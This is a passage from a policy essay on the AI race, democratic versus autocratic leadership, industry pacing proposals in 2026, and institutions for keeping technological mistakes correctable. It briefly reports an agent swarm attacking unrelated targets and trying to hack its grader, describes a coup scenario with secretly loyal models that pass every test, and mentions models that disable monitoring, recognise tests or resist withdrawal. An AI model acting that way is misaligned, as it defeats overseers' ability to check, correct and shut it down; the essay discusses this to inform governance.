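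The chance that democracies lead is hard even to define. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination when energy, factories and alliances matter too. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else, we should assume that the United States will still control it. The example doesn't cover this question because it treats the race and the loss of control as separate events, although in practice the advances that would make a lead decisive would also make a system harder to control.

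The example also treats permanent autocracy as just as bad as extinction. If someone instead considers life under a permanent autocracy at least a third as good as the good outcome, then with the original numbers they should prefer caution whatever the value of *a*.

### Would Chinese-led AI be worse?

In April 2025, a writer who was neither American nor Chinese asked on the forum LessWrong why so many people assumed that an American AGI would be better than a Chinese one. The replies to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* include a good informal version of the error-correction argument. One participant pointed out that Chinese censorship would make the world less likely to hear about warning signs and reckless decisions. Another thought that American voters would have several chances to change course before anyone settled the long-term future, while the Chinese people might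 have none. Participants also saw much less public concern in China about superintelligence, and could not name any Chinese lab staff who had resigned in protest over safety.

Others were not persuaded. One participant replied that leading laboratories publish little in any country, so American ones are equally opaque. Another cited a 2024 report by Concordia AI as evidence that Chinese experts do discuss AI safety, sometimes including the risk of extinction. A third expected the CCP to share the wealth from AI more fairly than American billionaires would. Someone replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to help consumers even in recessions.

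*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* raises a different objection, that an authoritarian government does not necessarily threaten other countries. It notes that Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. This is a fair objection to assuming that every autocracy will try to conquer others. It is weaker against the fear of lock-in, because a permanent dictatorship over 1.4 billion people would be a disaster even if it never invaded another country.

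*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* takes a roughly utilitarian view and argues that some common reasons for disliking the CCP are less decisive in the long run than they seem. The author accepts that such a future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake. But even a utilitarian has an error-correction reason to care about democracy, because a government that is wrong about welfare will keep making the same mistake if voters can't remove it.

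The most useful point in the LessWrong discussion was that the choice is usually between an American lead of three to six months and one of six to twelve months, and seldom between American AGI and Chinese AGI. In that case, racing adds a few months to the lead. Nobody knows whether those months justify an extra 15 percentage points of risk, because that depends on whether a short lead is enough to prevent a permanent autocracy.

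### Capture from within

The case for a democratic lead assumes that the leading country stays a democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a few people could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, which would pass every test and then support him in a coup. Or a small group could keep the best AI for cyberattacks, weapons design and political strategy to itself and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

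In one of their scenarios, the US government accepts the national security case for racing and, in 2030, brings advanced AI development together in a single project. The project's director replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty into every later model. The project is so far ahead that no outside organisation can find it. The armed forces install these models, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House.

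The scenario is fictional, but it illustrates a drawback of the large lead Aschenbrenner wanted. The further ahead one project is, the more time it has for safety, but the fewer outsiders can check it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent bodies, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

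Amodei also acknowledges that democracies armed with AI could turn it on their own people, much as an immune system can attack the body it protects. He wants a ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and he worries that too few people would have their "fingers on the button" of a drone army. He lists AI companies, by implication including his own, among those who might misuse AI.

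Dickens (2026), in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, thinks it makes little difference who wins the race. Dickens argues that whoever controls artificial superintelligence (ASI) could defeat any opposition. If the head of a government laboratory refused to hand it over, neither the president nor Congress could make him. Even with the alignment problem solved, liberal democracy would survive only if the controller allowed it.

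Dickens sees two possible ways out. AI might advance slowly and spread widely, so that no new system could overpower all the existing ones combined. But wide distribution makes misuse more likely. Alternatively, developers might build an ASI that protects democracy and refuses orders to end it. Such a system would have to resist attempts to change it, so nobody could correct a mistake in its design. It might also lock in today's form of democracy and prevent people from finding a better one.

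Several readers thought Dickens too pessimistic. They suggested that there might be many superintelligent systems that keep one another in check, and that a laboratory with such power would probably hand it to the elected government. They pointed out that J. Robert Oppenheimer did not use the atomic bomb to take over the United States. But Oppenheimer would have needed thousands of people to help him, and AI might remove that need. Another reader observed that over 95% of the world's people are not American and would have no say even if the laboratory did hand over control.

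Slower changes could weaken democracies as well. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted. Rulers extended the vote partly because they needed mass armies, taxes and educated workers, and automation reduces all three needs. Democracies also seem to have made better decisions than autocracies because information flows more freely in them, but AI could remove this weakness, one of autocracies' main ones, by helping autocrats process information. That would undermine the second premise of the error-correction argument, that democracies detect mistakes sooner. However, AI can't process information that frightened officials never record, so the weakness might shrink without disappearing.

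Von Knebel cites one study which found that only about one in five democracies avoids a complete breakdown once it has begun to turn autocratic. Most past breakdowns were not permanent, but AI might make future ones permanent.

In the worked example, the break-even point rises only from 68% to 71% if a tenth of democratic leads end in capture (permanent rule by a small group), whether or not democracies race. But racing probably makes capture more likely, because governments in a hurry centralise projects and keep them secret. If the chance of capture is a fifth under racing and a tenth under caution, caution is better at every value of *a*, though only slightly when *a* is 100%. If Dickens is right that any leader would probably end up as a permanent ruler, it hardly matters who leads. With a 90% chance of this for democracies and autocracies alike, the probability of a good outcome is 8%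 under racing and 9.5% under caution.

### The turn towards restraint in 2026

In the original example, caution reduces the democracies' chance of leading because only they slow down. If both sides slowed down equally, that chance could stay at 80%. The probability of a good outcome would then be about 86% if half of autocratic leads became permanent and 76% if all of them did. In either case, that is better than if the democracies raced or slowed down alone. In the second half of 2026, companies and governments began to discuss how to arrange a mutual slowdown.

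By September, Amodei had changed his mind about speed, and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

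He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could have learned little from the models of the time. Now they had much to study, so waiting had more option value, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He still wanted to preserve the American lead, but the third step was a change from June, when he had treated cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

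Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to the plan because it lets the industry police itself, especially when the company in the lead is the one suggesting it. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, a democratic coalition is too narrow to govern them. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and says the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks should have a leading role in setting standards.

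At the end of November, Amodei added proposals for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. That is a reasonable criticism of any example with fixed percentages, including the one above. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve the next one, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

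If a new generation takes 90 days to build and all work on the next one stops during the wait, a 14-day wait slows progress by about 13% and a 90-day wait halves it. The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models would keep working. A company that adopted the longer wait alone would soon fall behind, which may be why Anthropic chose the shorter one.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a starting point for shared standards. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards work before crossing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grew. Altman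 and Brockman thought that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

A limit on AI needs a measure, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after its initial training. A perplexity of eight means the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely ones. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures and, as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), accepted that this would show competitors where the company stood.

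In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied for the company on 4 December by publishing its figures too. He considers the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and companies could easily game it. His main objection is that it ignores the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards, so a company could stay under the limit and do more of that training instead.

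Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking three other things: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents doing it, and how a company divides its computing power. These relate more directly to the danger than perplexity does, but outsiders would need access to the company to check them.

Rivals who agree to slow down may also break the law. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. Competition law is based on the assumption that cartels harm the public by holding back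 products, and it doesn't obviously account for products that are dangerous because they are developed too quickly. But courts have good reason to be suspicious when an industry's largest companies ask for permission to coordinate.

Governments have promised less than the companies. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

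That month *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay is not a commitment to act, but the party controls what *Qiushi* prints, so it is some evidence against Amodei's earlier assumption that authoritarian countries would keep going.

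### Who can promise restraint and be believed?

Both sides gain from a mutual slowdown only if each believes that the other is slowing down. A democracy's promise to slow down is more easily believed, because journalists, courts, opposition parties and unhappy employees make a broken promise hard to hide. The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. But a democracy loses this advantage when it imposes secrecy. Few American legislators knew about the Manhattan Project, so a foreign government could hardly have relied on them to reveal it.

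Democratic governments are also worse at binding their successors. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement it had made with Iran three years earlier, although international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to it. Voters had elected a new president who thought the agreement was a mistake. Popper valued this power to reverse a predecessor's policy, but it makes a democracy's promise to hold back on AI for ten years less reliable. A dictator may stay in office long enough to keep such a promise, though nothing in his own country forces him to.

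Political scientists have studied the related question of whether other states believe a government's threats. James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who back down in public suffer politically, probably more so in democracies, so democracies' threats should be more credible. Jessica Weeks replied in 2008 that many autocrats can also lose office if they anger the officials around them. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) found no good evidence that democracies' threats work better. These studies cover threats rather than promises of restraint, but they give little reason to expect the credibility of such promises to differ much between democracies and autocracies.

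Inspection can partly replace trust. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their medium-range land-based missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. They destroyed almost 2,700 missiles in under four years, although one side was a democracy and the other a dictatorship. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would do a similar job inside AI companies. So far Anthropic has promised to admit them to its offices, but no government has agreed to admit a rival's inspectors to its data centres.

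## Which institutions keep mistakes correctable?

Inspectors can check whether developers keep to a limit, but somebody has to decide what the limit should be. A society that accepted both Popper's argument and its weakness would try to keep most mistakes recoverable and would give somebody the power to refuse steps that might be irreversible.

### Choices that are cheap to undo

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why mistakes with technology are hard to correct. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know enough about the technology's future harms to justify interfering. By the time the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow". In 1900, for example, governments could have changed the car's development in almost any way, but nobody knew which harms to prevent.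 By 1970 everyone knew about the smog and the road deaths, but people had chosen where to live and work on the assumption that they could drive.

Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* traces Collingridge's advice on choosing technologies to Popper's view that people cannot avoid error. Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem, so he advised people to choose technologies that let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. If nobody knows what a remedy would cost, the option with low fixed costs is preferable, because people lose less by abandoning it. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones, even if the small units were somewhat less efficient.

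Suppose that a flexible technology gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, while a more ambitious one gains 14 or loses 30. The flexible one is the better choice whenever the chance of failure is above 12.5%. Planners can therefore choose it without an accurate forecast, as long as they have reason to think the chance of failure is above that threshold.

A hospital that adopts an AI diagnostic system can follow this advice by continuing to train staff to work without it and by keeping a second supplier. Both precautions cost money every year and look wasteful while the system works. A hospital that skips them will be cheaper to run, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to disempower people gradually. Governments may therefore have to require such precautions, as they require fire escapes.

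Collingridge thought people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Genus and Stirling point out that this advice fits badly with problems such as climate change, which seem to need large and urgent action. Collingridge also did not explain how to identify everyone a technology will affect, or how those people could gain influence over it.

### Guarding against the worst while learning

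In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite some close calls. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA research, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They had assumed that regulators had botched the job, but found the process more intelligent than they expected.

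In their account, trial and error works well if the errors are bearable and people hear about them soon. Early pesticides roughly met these conditions. Beekeepers noticed their bees dying, simple tests confirmed the cause, and by the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until their trees had finished blossoming. DDT met the conditions less well, because persuasive evidence of its harm took about 25 years to accumulate.

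Where these conditions are missing, Morone and Woodhouse think regulators can often create them. They propose that regulators begin with strict protection against the worst outcome, then reduce uncertainty by testing the most important dangers and watching what happens in practice. Regulators can loosen or tighten the protections as they learn. This is still trial and error, but the early precautions are meant to prevent errors that people would not survive.

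American nuclear regulators assumed that designers and operators would make mistakes, and tried to make reactors able to tolerate them. They required safety margins, backup systems and, at first, a building strong enough to contain the worst credible accident. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 involved errors in design, maintenance, management and operation. Yet people living within 50 miles received an average dose of less than 1% of the radiation they get from natural sources in a year. The accident also showed that regulators had concentrated on dramatic failures, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and had paid too little attention to stuck valves and confused operators.

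The ozone case shows that a government can act on criticism before there is direct evidence of harm. The United States banned most fluorocarbon aerosols based on a scientific theory. But few other countries followed, and worldwide releases of ozone-depleting chemicals later returned to their earlier peak.

Morone and Woodhouse left out military technology, and they acknowledge that luck and delayed effects may explain part of the good record. The system they describe did worst on the greenhouse effect. Scientists diagnosed the problem well, but no government had gone beyond research, because the harm was slow, global, and caused by activities that whole economies depended on. Gradual disempowerment by AI would have all three features.

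### How biologists stopped and started again

Recombinant DNA research comes closest to their ideal. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that can cause tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacterium infected a laboratory worker and spread, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In 1973 scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and in 1974 its committee proposed a voluntary moratorium. At Asilomar in February 1975, scientists extended the moratorium for the riskiest work and agreed to do the rest under safety rules.

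The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976. They banned six types of experiment, including any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment, and required stricter containment for potentially more dangerous experiments among the rest. Some containment was physical, such as air locks. Researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would probably harm nobody.

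The public argument began only after the scientists had largely agreed among themselves. In the summer of 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, fought over a proposed laboratory at Harvard. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none reached the floor.

Meanwhile, researchers tested whether the fears were justified. Volunteers swallowed as many as ten billion of the weakened bacteria, all of which died within a few days. In another experiment, scientists tried to create a dangerous organism by inserting a virus's DNA into the bacteria, which they then gave to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so much less often than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its guidelines four times between 1978 and 1982, and by spring 1982 it no longer prohibited any type of experiment.

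Critics suspected that scientists had united to protect their own work from regulation. NIH both funded and regulated the research, and it was not told to add representatives of public interest groups to its advisory committee until 1978, when the controversy was fading. Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest played some part. But the Atomic Energy Commission had the same double role, and nuclear experts went on disagreeing in public for decades. Morone and Woodhouse think the main difference was that biologists could contain the worst case and test how likely it was, while nuclear engineers could do neither with confidence.

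The guidelines have remained open to correction. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the nearly 50-year-old guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce the burden on low-risk research.

### An experiment that nobody should try

Many biologists take a much stricter view of mirror life. All known organisms are built from molecules with a particular handedness, and a mirror organism would use the reversed versions. Immune systems might fail to detect mirror bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to eat them, so a small number could spread widely and cause fatal infections. In 2024 a group of 38 scientists asked colleagues not to create such organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Their article in *Science*, quoted by GMWatch, included organisms "with engineered biocontainment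 measures" in this request, whereas in 1976 biological containment had been the reason that research could go ahead.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that trial and error would fail with mirror life because the first successful experiment might also be the moment containment becomes impossible, with few reliable warning signs beforehand. They therefore want the United States to promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so, and to work with China on shared restraint. They oppose keeping the subject secret because scientists around the world have the necessary skills and materials, and because secrecy would breed mistrust.

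So far the restraint has been partly voluntary. Some of the scientists behind the 2024 appeal wrote in Think Global Health that self-restraint was not enough and governments had to make it policy. In July 2026 the White House approved ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for the most dangerous biological research. According to CITI Program, the prohibition covers creating mirror organisms, but stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium.

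Nobody can build a mirror cell yet, so this restraint has not faced a hard test. But WHO (2026) reported in February that scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria. A month later the United Nations' scientific advisory board, quoted by BBC Science Focus, found that laboratories had made several of the basic parts.

### Does AI share the conditions that made restraint possible?

The table compares the two biological cases with the development of the most capable AI systems.

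| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1970s | Mirror life | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People can recognise the dangerous step | Yes, by type of experiment | Yes, a living mirror cell | Only roughly |
| Researchers can test the danger safely | Yes | Only in part | Only in part |
| Waiting costs little | Yes, for a few years | Yes | No |
| Public funders have leverage | Yes | Some | Little |
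| Most experts agree about the risk | Yes, by about 1977 | Largely | No |

The most important difference may be how much people lose by waiting. NTI's *Risky Business* notes that mirror life has no practical benefit, so a scientist who gives it up loses little more than an interesting project. An AI company that stops may lose its business, and patients may lose treatments that AI would have helped to find. NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, but private investors pay for most advanced AI.

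It is also hard to say exactly what AI developers should refrain from doing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies tend to manage a risk better when they understand its causes, even if the technology is new. Biologists could test whether a particular bacterium survives in the gut, but nobody yet has an equally definite test for whether an AI system would resist control once it was able to.

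AI development is easier to monitor than biological research in one respect. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which only a few companies can afford and which are hard to hide, while a mirror cell might be made in an ordinary-looking laboratory. A government that wanted to stop the most advanced AI work on its territory would know where to send inspectors, at least until smaller machines could train equally capable models.

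### Devices for acting in time

People have proposed several safeguards to keep AI mistakes correctable. Their value depends largely on whether they take effect before a mistake happens and on who can overrule them.

A developer that releases a model in stages can write down beforehand what would make it halt the release, such as one confirmed case of the model disabling its own monitoring. Setting such conditions honestly is easier before customers are waiting. The conditions protect the public before a wide release, but they don't prevent mistakes during training or in the developer's own use of the model. Small trials also miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million uses, a trial of 100,000 uses has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. The developer can also overrule its own conditions unless a regulator can enforce them.

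A requirement to prove safety before deployment gives a regulator the power to refuse. Bengio proposes extending the requirement to training, which would let the regulator act earlier. But it is hard to know what would count as proof. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a safety goal for reactors. Morone and Woodhouse calculate that, for a reactor with 200 people living within a mile, the goal allowed at most a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that killed one of them. A hundred such reactors would have to run for about 300 years without a fatal accident to confirm this at the usual 95% level. Regulators therefore had to rely on analysing how individual failures might combine, which leaves out combinations nobody has thought of.

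AI developers have less experience to draw on than reactor engineers had, and their products change every few months. In practice, a proof of safety would be an argument that capable outsiders had tried and failed to break, which would still be worth requiring. A law that demanded certainty would probably end up rarely applied, like the Delaney Clause, an American rule against adding any amount of a cancer-causing substance to food. Officials found that rule unrealistic as chemists learned to detect smaller and smaller traces of such substances in almost everything.

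In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to find early warning signs of advances in AI. Experts would map which advances are likely to make others possible. An advance that leads to many others is a good "canary", because people could see it before the more dangerous ones arrived. Cremer and Whittlestone hoped that this would give the public time to influence the technology. The method depends on experts drawing the map correctly. AISI's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor is the kind of sign Cremer and Whittlestone had in mind, but it does not by itself oblige any company to change its plans. A legislature could decide in advance what must happen after a given sign, for instance that training above a certain scale stops until a review is complete. Officials might still ignore the sign, but they would have to do so openly.

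Institutions can also require more than a simple majority for steps that may be irreversible, as many countries do for changes to their constitutions. Suppose a licensing board has nine members, each with an independent 20% chance of misjudging a proposal. If five votes are enough, the board approves 2% of dangerous proposals and blocks 2% of safe ones. If it needs seven votes, it approves only 0.03% of dangerous proposals but blocks 26% of safe ones. If safe and dangerous proposals are equally common, the higher threshold is worthwhile only when a wrong approval is more than about 13 times as bad as a wrong refusal, which could easily be the case for an irreversible step but seldom for an ordinary product. The higher threshold would protect less if members tended to make the same errors, as is also true of laboratories.

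A higher voting threshold helps only if developers need permission to proceed. If they may proceed until a legislature forbids it, requiring a two-thirds vote makes them harder to stop. Requiring a two-thirds vote to lift a ban would also make a mistaken ban harder to correct.

A final way to keep mistakes correctable is to build AI systems that accept being shut down. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal reported that the draft puts human control above capability and above finishing a task. Under the code, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A written code cannot guarantee that a trained model will follow it, especially when the model has learned to recognise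 tests.

Shutdown usually comes after something has started to go wrong, so it depends on somebody noticing in time. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that identifiable human institutions must hold the authority to override a governing AI, and that using it must not require abilities they lack. A regulator who cannot detect a problem has no reason to use an off switch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web. If the company alone chooses that person, the switch protects the public from the model but not from the company, so courts or regulators would also need the power to order a shutdown.

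### Who may refuse?

Any special rule for irreversible steps requires somebody to decide which steps are irreversible. A company has reason to call its next model an ordinary product, and its opponents have reason to call it the point of no return. Engineers can estimate how hard a step would be to undo, but Dahl's objection to rule by experts applies to them too.

Collingridge's idea of the cost of correction suggests a partial answer. A regulator could ask a developer to withdraw a system in a drill, and treat the release as irreversible if the drill fails. The burden of proof would then fall on the developer, who knows the system best. This test would work well for a hospital's diagnostic software, and published model weights would fail it immediately because they can't be recalled. But a successful drill shows only that a company can withdraw a model that doesn't resist, and the most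 dangerous models might resist.

In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House AI adviser Alex Pascal argue that the public should have a say much earlier. They object that the debate about guardrails skips the question of whether people want AGI at all, and that a few people at a few companies are making that choice for everyone. Some of those companies invite suggestions from the public, but they still decide which questions to ask and will tend to put their investors first when interests conflict. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as evidence that societies can choose to slow or stop a technology, and they would want a well-funded public developer to work alongside the private ones if the public did want AGI.

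Lazar and Pascal would be worried even about an AGI that did exactly what people asked. Clubs, schools and government agencies would all have good reason to let it design and enforce their rules if it did this better than officials. People might then let it choose their priorities as well. They would still be able to overrule it, but Lazar and Pascal expect them to stop doing so, as people often do when they supervise automated systems. The result would be much the same as the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but convenience would cause it more than competition.

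The case for a right to refuse is strongest when a step may be irreversible, but it is less clear who should be asked, or when. Approval by American voters would not amount to consent from the rest of humanity. Companies are also approaching AGI through a long series of releases, so there may be no single moment for voters to say yes or no. A referendum on AGI in general would give regulators little guidance on whether to allow a particular model.

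No country has put the question to its voters in that form. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC reported that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. People can hold that view and still want AI to cure diseases, so the poll does not show that a majority would forbid AGI. But the result makes it hard for companies to claim that the public consents to their present speed.

Some opponents have gone to court instead. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking for an order to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. A court order can come before the harm, and a judge can change or lift it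 later, so it has some of the qualities Collingridge wanted. But the judge has to decide whether the companies broke California law, which is a much narrower question than whether anyone should build such systems, and the order would not bind a developer in China. A legislature could take up the wider question. It could also let a regulator halt particular steps, and revise the regulator's instructions as people learned more, as NIH revised its guidelines.
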